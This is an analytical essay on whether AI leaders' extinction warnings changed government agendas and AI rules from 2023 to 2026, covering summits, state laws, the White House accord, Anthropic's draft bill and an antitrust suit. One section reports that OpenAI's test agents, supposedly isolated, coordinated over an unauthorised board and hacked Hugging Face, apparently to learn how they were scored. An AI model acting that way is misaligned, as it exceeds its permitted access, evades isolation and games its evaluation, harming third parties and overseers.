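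Congressional leaders did much less. The House had four working days left before the midterm elections, and Johnson, now Speaker, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but no wider effort to regulate AI. Some Democrats were unconvinced too. Speaking to Solender about Coxon, the senior Democrat on one committee said, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

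Amodei, Musk and Altman called for a slowdown on Saturday the 12th, and President Trump answered them on Monday. He posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls rogue AI concerns a 'sick conspiracy'*, 2026). He also claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The chief executives evidently got the president's attention within two days, but not his agreement. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI on Tuesday, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators on Wednesday.

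Trump's position then began to shift. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September he announced he would appoint a new official to lead AI policy. He still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), published on 25 September. Four days later he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies at the White House. *Trump's AI summit* (Kumar, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Brockman among the attendees.

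On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its members include the vice president, the defence secretary and Sacks, and that its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it until mid-February 2027 to work out what the government should do. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders had warned companies that week to report incidents promptly, but that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

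The accord came 21 days after Coxon's post, whereas in 2023 Sunak announced his summit 77 days after the pause letter. Officials in 2026 already had plans for AI that they could revive or adapt, so the faster response doesn't show that the later warnings were more persuasive.

Some of these plans were several months old. In May, concern about Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before their release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that a 90-day review would slow American companies. In August the White House was considering a national AI regulator. One possible template was FINRA, through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International,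 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Trump phoned Zuckerberg about the plan in the week of 17 August, and that Zuckerberg objected and argued that anyone Trump appointed to the regulator should share his preference for light rules. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) adds that industry would have run the regulator under either option being considered.

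Zuckerberg also seems to have started the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he began thinking about it at a state dinner for Chinese leader Xi Jinping the week before the signing. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that he proposed it at the dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

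These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, Zuckerberg, who had spent years playing down the danger, had more direct influence on the White House that autumn than any other technologist. The warnings could still have mattered by making Trump want something to announce, even if Zuckerberg decided what it was.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is the main alternative to the September warnings as an explanation for governments taking up the issue. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined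 the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

As a focusing event, the break-in was much more specific than the launch of ChatGPT. It had a known date, a responsible company and a victim, and it suggested the obvious demand that AI companies keep their agents from attacking other people's computers. Official responses often referred to it. In the week of Coxon's post, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI because of the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over it, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the White House accord contains a promise that AI systems will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording fits the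 break-in much better than a warning about extinction does.

Timing is the best argument that the warnings had an effect beyond that of the break-in. Hawley acted at least five weeks after the break-in but within days of Coxon's post, and the rush of calls from Congress also began with the post. If the break-in had been enough, members could have made the same demands in July or August. But Congress is normally away from Washington in August, and METR's findings came out only that month. Coxon posted the day after Labor Day, when American politics usually resumes after the summer, so some of the response credited to him may have been a delayed response to the break-in.

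The break-in and the warnings were also not entirely separate causes. Amodei gave the attack as one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown, so some of its influence came through his essay. The damage in July was limited, but he told people to see it as an early sign that a larger group of agents might take over the internet. Researchers who held the warnings constant would therefore leave out the influence the break-in had through them, while ignoring the break-in would mean crediting Amodei with the effect of the event itself.

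The White House also had electoral reasons to act. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 55 percent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites another poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Local opposition to data centres was another problem for Republicans. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology. The break-in added to those fears and the warnings may have too, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

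### What officials gave as their reasons

An official citing a statement to explain a decision is better evidence of influence than timing alone. The clearest case is Sunak's speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. He warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely, then quoted the extinction statement in full. He attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts and did not mention Altman or Amodei. This supports the view that the statement influenced the summit, but it also suggests that the professors' signatures were at least as useful to him as the chief executives'.

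Officials may quote technologists in public to support a decision they made for other reasons. Sunak also wanted Britain to become the home of global AI safety regulation, as he said five days after announcing the summit. That goal would have appealed to him whether or not he feared human extinction.

President Biden's staff gave a different explanation for his executive order on AI, which he signed two days before the summit began. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard how software could clone a voice. Reed added that the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, had given Biden more to worry about. Reed may have been partly joking, but he did not credit a technologist's warning. Senator Kelly credited ChatGPT with putting AI on the Senate's agenda and also did not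 mention the warnings.

The table sets the main official actions beside the evidence that connects them to a cause.

| Official action | What came before it | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| European legislators ask for a summit, 17 April 2023 | Pause letter, 26 days earlier | They cited the letter |
| Sunak announces the Bletchley summit, 7 June 2023 | Meeting with three chief executives, 14 days earlier; extinction statement, 8 days earlier | He quoted the statement in October |
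| Biden's executive order, 30 October 2023 | ChatGPT, both letters, meetings with chief executives | An aide mentioned fake images, voice cloning and a film |
| Members of Congress call for urgent action, 9–11 September 2026 | Coxon's post, 1 to 3 days earlier | Timing, and Solender's reporting |
| Hawley investigates OpenAI, September 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face in July; Coxon's post that week | The investigation was about the break-in |
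| Trump rejects new guardrails, 14 September 2026 | Chief executives' calls for a slowdown, 2 days earlier | He was replying to them |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Break-in, warnings, polls, state dinner | Reports that Zuckerberg wrote the draft |

The evidence that governments took up the issue because prominent technologists raised it is strongest for Europe in 2023, where politicians cited joint letters that many scientists had also signed. The evidence is weaker for the United States, where no official in the cases in the table publicly gave a chief executive's warning as the reason for a new measure.

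Some influence may not appear in the public record. Sunak and Biden both met chief executives in private, and Trump speaks to them by phone. Diaries, briefing notes and early drafts could show whether officials changed a plan after one of these conversations. American law lets the public request Biden's presidential records from January 2030.

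## Whether the warnings changed the content of rules, and who gained

### Licensing, from Altman's testimony to export controls

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman asked for an agency that could license powerful AI models. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing, published a framework for a bill under which an independent body would license companies that build advanced general-purpose models. Congress never passed such a bill, and no American statute requires a licence to train or release a model.

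OpenAI also stopped asking for licences. By May 2025 Altman was saying that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and in June 2026 the company published its own framework for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's framework cannot block a model's release. Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published one that was closer to what Altman had once wanted. It proposed tests modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration and would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed.

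That same month, the government imposed something like licensing by other means. In April Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that on 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says this forced Anthropic to withdraw public access. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

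FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that the government cited a weakness in Fable's safeguards as its reason for acting, though Anthropic considered the weakness less serious than officials did. Officials were reacting to what particular models could do, and used powers they already had. Anthropic, whose chief executive had been one of the most persistent in warning about AI, was the first company to lose sales. The executive order President Trump signed that month created only a voluntary programme for showing models to the government before release.

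### Compute thresholds, from Biden's order to New York

At the 2023 hearing Altman also said that the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was to set a threshold for computing power, although he thought a test of what models can do would be more accurate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a computing threshold. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, security and safety test results, but they did not have to wait for permission. Many researchers had recommended such a threshold, so the order is only weak evidence of Altman's influence.

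A common rule of thumb for the computation used in training a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, just over 10²⁶.

CSIS found that this threshold became the reference point for most state bills and a benchmark for negotiators of the EU's AI Act around the same time. The Europeans chose a lower one. Under the Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵, they must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European AI Office can add a smaller model to the upper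 tier if it thinks the model is dangerous enough.

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went much further. One of the bill's official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The connection between the statement and the bill therefore came through an advocacy group, not through any of the chief executives who had signed the statement. The bill covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to be able to shut the models down completely, and companies that rented out large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

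Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report and, a year after the veto, signed Wiener's milder SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025.

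Both laws lost provisions before they were enacted. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and legislators added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 but later removed it. An early version of RAISE also included outside evaluation, which met fierce opposition, and whistleblower protections. The signed version has neither. Illinois, by contrast, kept compulsory outside evaluation in its SB 315. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while those that became law were modest and resembled what companies already did.

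The thresholds have stayed close to the one in Biden's order, but the duties attached to them are mostly lighter than those in SB 1047. Negotiation with the industry explains this change better than public alarm does, because alarm would probably have made the duties heavier as models improved quickly between 2024 and 2025.

### The repeal, and the campaign against state laws

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their platform the previous summer, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Andreessen had endorsed Trump during the campaign, partly because of Biden's AI policy, and later said that a meeting with Biden's officials about AI had horrified him. His support may have contributed to the repeal, but a Republican president might have revoked a Democratic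 order anyway, and the complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas" had little to do with start-ups.

Technologists had a clearer part in what followed. David Sacks was one of three officials who signed the introduction to America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money for AI, and to limit the money if those rules might make the funding less effective. The Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and assigned Sacks to help draft a federal law that would override them.

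An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so preemption still depended on judges or Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month. The December order still bears on the distraction argument, because the only state law it criticised by name addressed a present harm. Colorado had passed that law in 2024 to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the order claimed it might force models to produce false results. The threat to Colorado's law came from people who wanted less regulation of every kind, and Sacks had spent that year calling fears of AI catastrophe mistaken.

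### Whose requests the Action Plan met

Before writing the Action Plan, the White House asked for public comments and received 10,068. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and had a language model sort all of them by the sender's type and outlook. The model discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague. Of the remaining 9,583, large technology companies had sent 16, smaller ones and investors 249, and everyone else 9,318.

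The large companies' positions had changed a lot since 2023. OpenAI and Google, whose AI chiefs had signed the extinction statement, both wanted federal law to override state rules. Carvão and colleagues found that hardly anyone in the industry except Anthropic argued for safety measures. The table compares some of the requests with the published plan.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
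|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, the investor General Catalyst | Put financial pressure on states, but proposed no specific law |
| Support openly released models | Meta, IBM | Endorsed them |
| Have the government test models for national security risks | Anthropic | Endorsed such tests |
| Make developers test models that pose critical security risks | Anthropic | Did not require it |
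| Require bias audits and impact assessments | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Did not adopt it, and proposed removing diversity from federal guidance on AI risk |
| Protect creative work, regulate strictly or halt development | Hundreds of commenters | Adopted none of these |

The 16 large companies did better than the 9,318 other commenters, but this does not show that their letters persuaded anyone. In January, before the White House asked for comments, Trump had already ordered the removal of "barriers" to American leadership in AI, so the companies may have been asking for what they expected to get. The comments are also a poor guide to public opinion, since people chose whether to write, and the largest group included trade associations and the bank JPMorgan Chase as well as ordinary citizens.

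Anthropic's submission presented dangerous AI mainly as a threat to national security, from stolen models and foreign adversaries. The plan adopted the parts that fitted this framing but left out the compulsory tests. A warning about catastrophe could apparently still influence a government that disliked regulation, provided the remedy called for government action and placed no new duty on companies.

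### An accord, a ban and a leaked draft

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. An internal team and an outside auditor must each check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members must receive the reports.

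Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation. The accord includes only a weak form of the first of three steps Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier. He wanted outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, and companies to agree on a slower pace.

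Six days before the accord, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale might meet that definition. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

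The bill's pause resembles the one in the 2023 letter, and its ban resembles the Future of Life Institute's appeal of October 2025, which no head of a leading AI company signed. The bill, which has not become law, therefore fits the strongest warnings but goes far beyond what Amodei, Altman or Hassabis had requested.

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. Under the bill's main test, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

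The figure of 50 comes from existing state law, since California's SB 53 has the same threshold. Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people. The low threshold makes the law useful even to someone who doubts that extinction is possible, since a single AI-assisted attack on a hospital network might qualify. But the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" make the test harder to meet, and the dangers Amodei describes might arise with little notice.

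Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports a critic's objection that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

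The preemption clause would override SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, but states could still legislate on child safety and some other subjects. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks this might make a dangerous model harder to stop. He prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would also override state laws on advanced AI, but would set standards for evaluators instead of letting them certify themselves. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered an earlier, broader draft from the same two members the best federal safety framework so far, but harmful overall because it would override so much state law.

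Anthropic told Politico that its draft followed the framework it had published in June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Which risks the rules cover

If talk of extinction drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms, the new rules should address catastrophe and neglect harms such as discrimination and fraud. The table includes two laws unrelated to catastrophe, Colorado's and the federal Take It Down Act, because leaving them out would make the test unfair.

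| Instrument | Status | Catastrophic risks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary | Testing for biological and cyber risks | Watermarks; research on bias and privacy |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Reports on models above 10²⁶ operations | Instructions to agencies on discrimination, privacy and work |
| Colorado's AI law, May 2024 | Enacted, then delayed | None | Discrimination in hiring, lending and similar decisions |
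| EU AI Act, 2024 | Taking effect in stages | Risk assessment, security and incident reports above 10²⁵ operations | Bans on some uses; duties for uses such as hiring |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety plans, audits, shutdown | None directly |
| Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Federal law | None | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Enacted | Published safety plans, incident reports | None directly |
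| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Enacted | Published safety plans, incident reports | None directly |
| Trump's order on state laws, December 2025 | Issued | Threatens state rules | Threatens state rules, with an exception for child safety |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Introduced | Ban, pause, new agency | None named in the sponsors' summary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Monitoring, audits, board oversight | None named |
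| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Not introduced | Outside evaluation, court orders | Leaves child safety and some other matters to states |

The companies' two sets of White House promises give the distraction argument its best support. In 2023 the companies promised to work on bias and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. The only present harm their 2026 accord names is hacking, which AI agents had already done. Biden's order also fits O'Sullivan's complaint that its firmest duties concerned very large models. It required companies to report on those models, but on discrimination it mostly instructed federal agencies. Some of those instructions had force, since agencies had to meet minimum standards before using AI in decisions that affected people's rights.

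Other evidence points the opposite way. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including bills on faked election material and sexual images. The EU AI Act covers both kinds of risk, and its code of practice includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that developers of the largest models must consider. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, while the duties on large models had already begun that August. The Commission said companies and regulators needed more time to prepare, not that catastrophe mattered more.

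American legislators tend to write separate laws for separate problems, so the fact that SB 53 doesn't cover discrimination is not evidence that they neglected it. Duball reports that state legislatures have concentrated on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes congressional talks in June 2026 over a deal that would override state AI laws in exchange for legislation on online safety, which addresses present harms. Members could offer this trade only because online safety had strong support of its own.

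None of this shows how many laws on present harms would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. But the main obstacle to those laws has been opposition to regulation in general, and the companies also fought rules on catastrophe.

### What the companies lobbied for

Once the EU had a bill, OpenAI pushed against costly rules, whereas the investors' version of regulatory capture requires AI companies to push for them. In September 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper sent to EU officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk, as *TIME* revealed the following June. The version of the AI Act that the Parliament approved that June did not put them in that category, although it gave their developers other duties. On 24 May 2023, eight days after urging the Senate to require licences, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act.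 He withdrew the remark within days.

Altman offered to accept licences for future systems while OpenAI resisted strict duties on the ones it was selling. This gives some support to critics who say companies used warnings of extinction to escape regulation. The timing weakens that charge, since OpenAI sent its paper opposing those duties eight months before his testimony and two months before ChatGPT came out. Still, Altman did not tell the senators about the paper.

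SB 1047 gave AI companies a better opportunity for regulatory capture, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, although no federal rules were close to passing. Anthropic asked for changes to limit the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. After Wiener made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Musk supported it. A company that hoped to use the bill against smaller rivals would have supported it more strongly than any of these companies did, except perhaps Musk's.

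The same split appeared over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California by following federal or European rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's whole code of practice, but Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the one on copyright. That is the clearest case of a company accepting rules about catastrophe while rejecting rules about a present harm, as one would expect if the distraction argument were right.

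Anthropic's position on preemption changed with the alternatives available. In 2025 Amodei opposed the ten-year freeze, though CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he was willing to let a later national standard replace state disclosure rules. In June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The October draft would provide a federal law, but critics doubt that it is rigorous. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from an administration that had already taken its models off the market. That motive is commercial but has little to do with keeping small companies out.

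### Who bears the cost

SB 53 and RAISE put their main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. This exempts small companies from those duties, for which a fixed compliance cost would be the greatest burden.

How soon cheaper computing would bring start-ups over the compute threshold depends on the cost of a training run, which is roughly

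cost = Cp / 3600s

where C is the number of operations, p is the price of renting one chip for an hour, and s is the number of useful operations the chip performs each second. With p at $2 and s at 4 × 10¹⁴, which are plausible round figures for chips of 2023, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million. If that cost halved every two and a half years, it would fall to $10 million in about nine and a half years. The revenue condition would protect a small company even then, unless legislators removed it. A lower threshold has more reach. Digital Applied's *Anthropic’s AI Policy Blueprint* (2026) puts the trigger in Anthropic's June framework at 10²⁵ operations, or about $14 million on the same assumptions, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Without a revenue condition, such a rule could burden new competitors.

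Few companies were near the higher threshold. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, only three models had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the real number may be higher. About 15 more models fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where the EU's stricter duties apply.

A law can hurt small companies even if it exempts them. Many start-ups build their products on models that Meta and others release for anyone to modify, and opponents of SB 1047 argued that its penalties would discourage such releases. A start-up could lose its cheapest source of models even if the law placed no duties on it. SB 53 reduces this problem because it does not require modified copies to be shut down.

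The evidence therefore counts against the claim that large companies used fear to obtain rules that burden small rivals. Companies instead influenced the law by helping to remove audits and shutdown requirements. The remaining rules were close to their existing practice, so the law added little burden. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator. The public still gained something, because a company that ignores the safety plan it published under SB 53 may be breaking the law, whereas it could abandon a voluntary plan at any time.

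### The antitrust suit over the slowdown

In September 2026, the chief executives' calls for a slowdown raised a legal problem that their earlier warnings had not. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. Amodei acknowledged this in his essay and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting the work.

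Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. For example, a subscriber who would value a better model at an extra $5 a month would lose $30 if the agreement delayed it by six months. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

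The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a complaint has had to contain facts suggesting that rivals agreed to act together, rather than independently doing similar things. Three rivals endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it, which is suggestive, but Hassabis said the details needed work, and none of them named a date or a limit.

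The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together and would profit from the result. Chief executives who want a slowdown therefore have a reason to ask for legislation apart from any wish to hurt small rivals, because a pace set by law would expose them to much less legal risk than one they set themselves.

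A private slowdown would also be a strange way to gain from regulatory capture, because Meta, Chinese developers and start-ups would remain free to catch up while the four leaders held back. The leaders could still benefit by spending less on the race, but they would benefit more if a law made everyone else slow down too. The waiver Amodei requested would have allowed only certain conversations about safety, and a binding agreement on pace might have needed a broader exemption.

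## Whether the speakers' interests discredited the warnings

The subscribers who sued over the proposed slowdown treated it as a deal among competitors, and many politicians were just as suspicious of the warnings behind it. People who argue about this often confuse whether the speakers were sincere with whether anyone believed them, though listeners can doubt a sincere speaker or believe a cynical one. Warnings can change the public and policy agendas only if listeners take them seriously, and listeners decide whether to do so partly by guessing at the speaker's motives.

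### Who warns, and since when

Most heads of the largest technology firms did not join in the talk of extinction, which suggests that it was not good for business in general. In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on television in June 2023, called for regulation and did not answer the question. Sundar Pichai of Google did say that year that humanity might lose control of AI, but of the people running the largest technology companies at the end of 2024, only Musk had said outright that AI might end humanity.

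Nvidia's market value grew about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, while Huang was comparing AI to a microwave, so a company can profit from AI without frightening anyone. This is only moderate evidence that the people who gave the warnings were sincere, because, as O'Sullivan points out, unprofitable companies have more need to impress investors.

The founders' statements from before they had anything to sell are better evidence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. Amodei took part when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to make AI companies cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in September 2026. He also hired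 a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that they build a coalition of laboratories. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

The argument is weaker for Altman. He first warned about AI in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, but by May he was proposing an AI project to Musk. An early warning also does not prove that someone still holds the same view years later, when they have shares to sell.

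Alexander also argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried as their leaders. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The fear is therefore common among people with no company to promote, though the survey did not compare them with chief executives. Some of those who dismiss the danger also have a financial interest in AI. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs a $3 billion AI company, and Huang sells AI chips. If Amodei's shares are a reason to discount his warnings, these interests are also a reason to discount LeCun's and Huang's reassurances.

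### Emails and a journal

Private messages are useful evidence because the writers were not addressing investors or voters. Musk v. OpenAI made many of them public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Altman's email to Musk is consistent with either a real fear of AI or a sales pitch. Musk had been warning about AI for months and could afford to fund a laboratory, so someone who only wanted his support might have written the same thing. If Altman meant it, the email shows how fear of AI can lead a person to start an AI company. Someone who thinks nobody can stop a dangerous technology may decide it is safest to build it before a less careful rival does.

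An email from September 2017 is harder to explain as flattery. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and objected to a structure that could give Musk absolute control. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* gives a similar account of why the negotiations failed. It adds that both sides had already agreed to create a for-profit company and that OpenAI refused to merge with Tesla. OpenAI wrote this account as a defendant, but the email long predates the lawsuit.

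The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that Brockman wrote in his private journal about aspiring to $1 billion and called the nonprofit mission "a lie". The judge cited the journal when she refused to dismiss the case. OpenAI says Musk picked out snippets that mean something very different in context. Either way, the entries are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, but because they concern money and the company's structure, they reveal little about whether he thought AI was dangerous.

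At the 2026 trial, both sides claimed to be protecting the safety mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as its defender. Altman testified that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, and that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not settle whether either man was really afraid of AI. But for three weeks each side gave the public reasons to distrust the other, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) summarises one journalist's view that both were giving up the "moral high ground".

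### Why experts signed the pause letter

Most people who signed the pause letter were not chief executives, and their motives were different. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers for *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, including retired academics, law professors and company heads.

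Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. The signers' worries included misinformation, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power.

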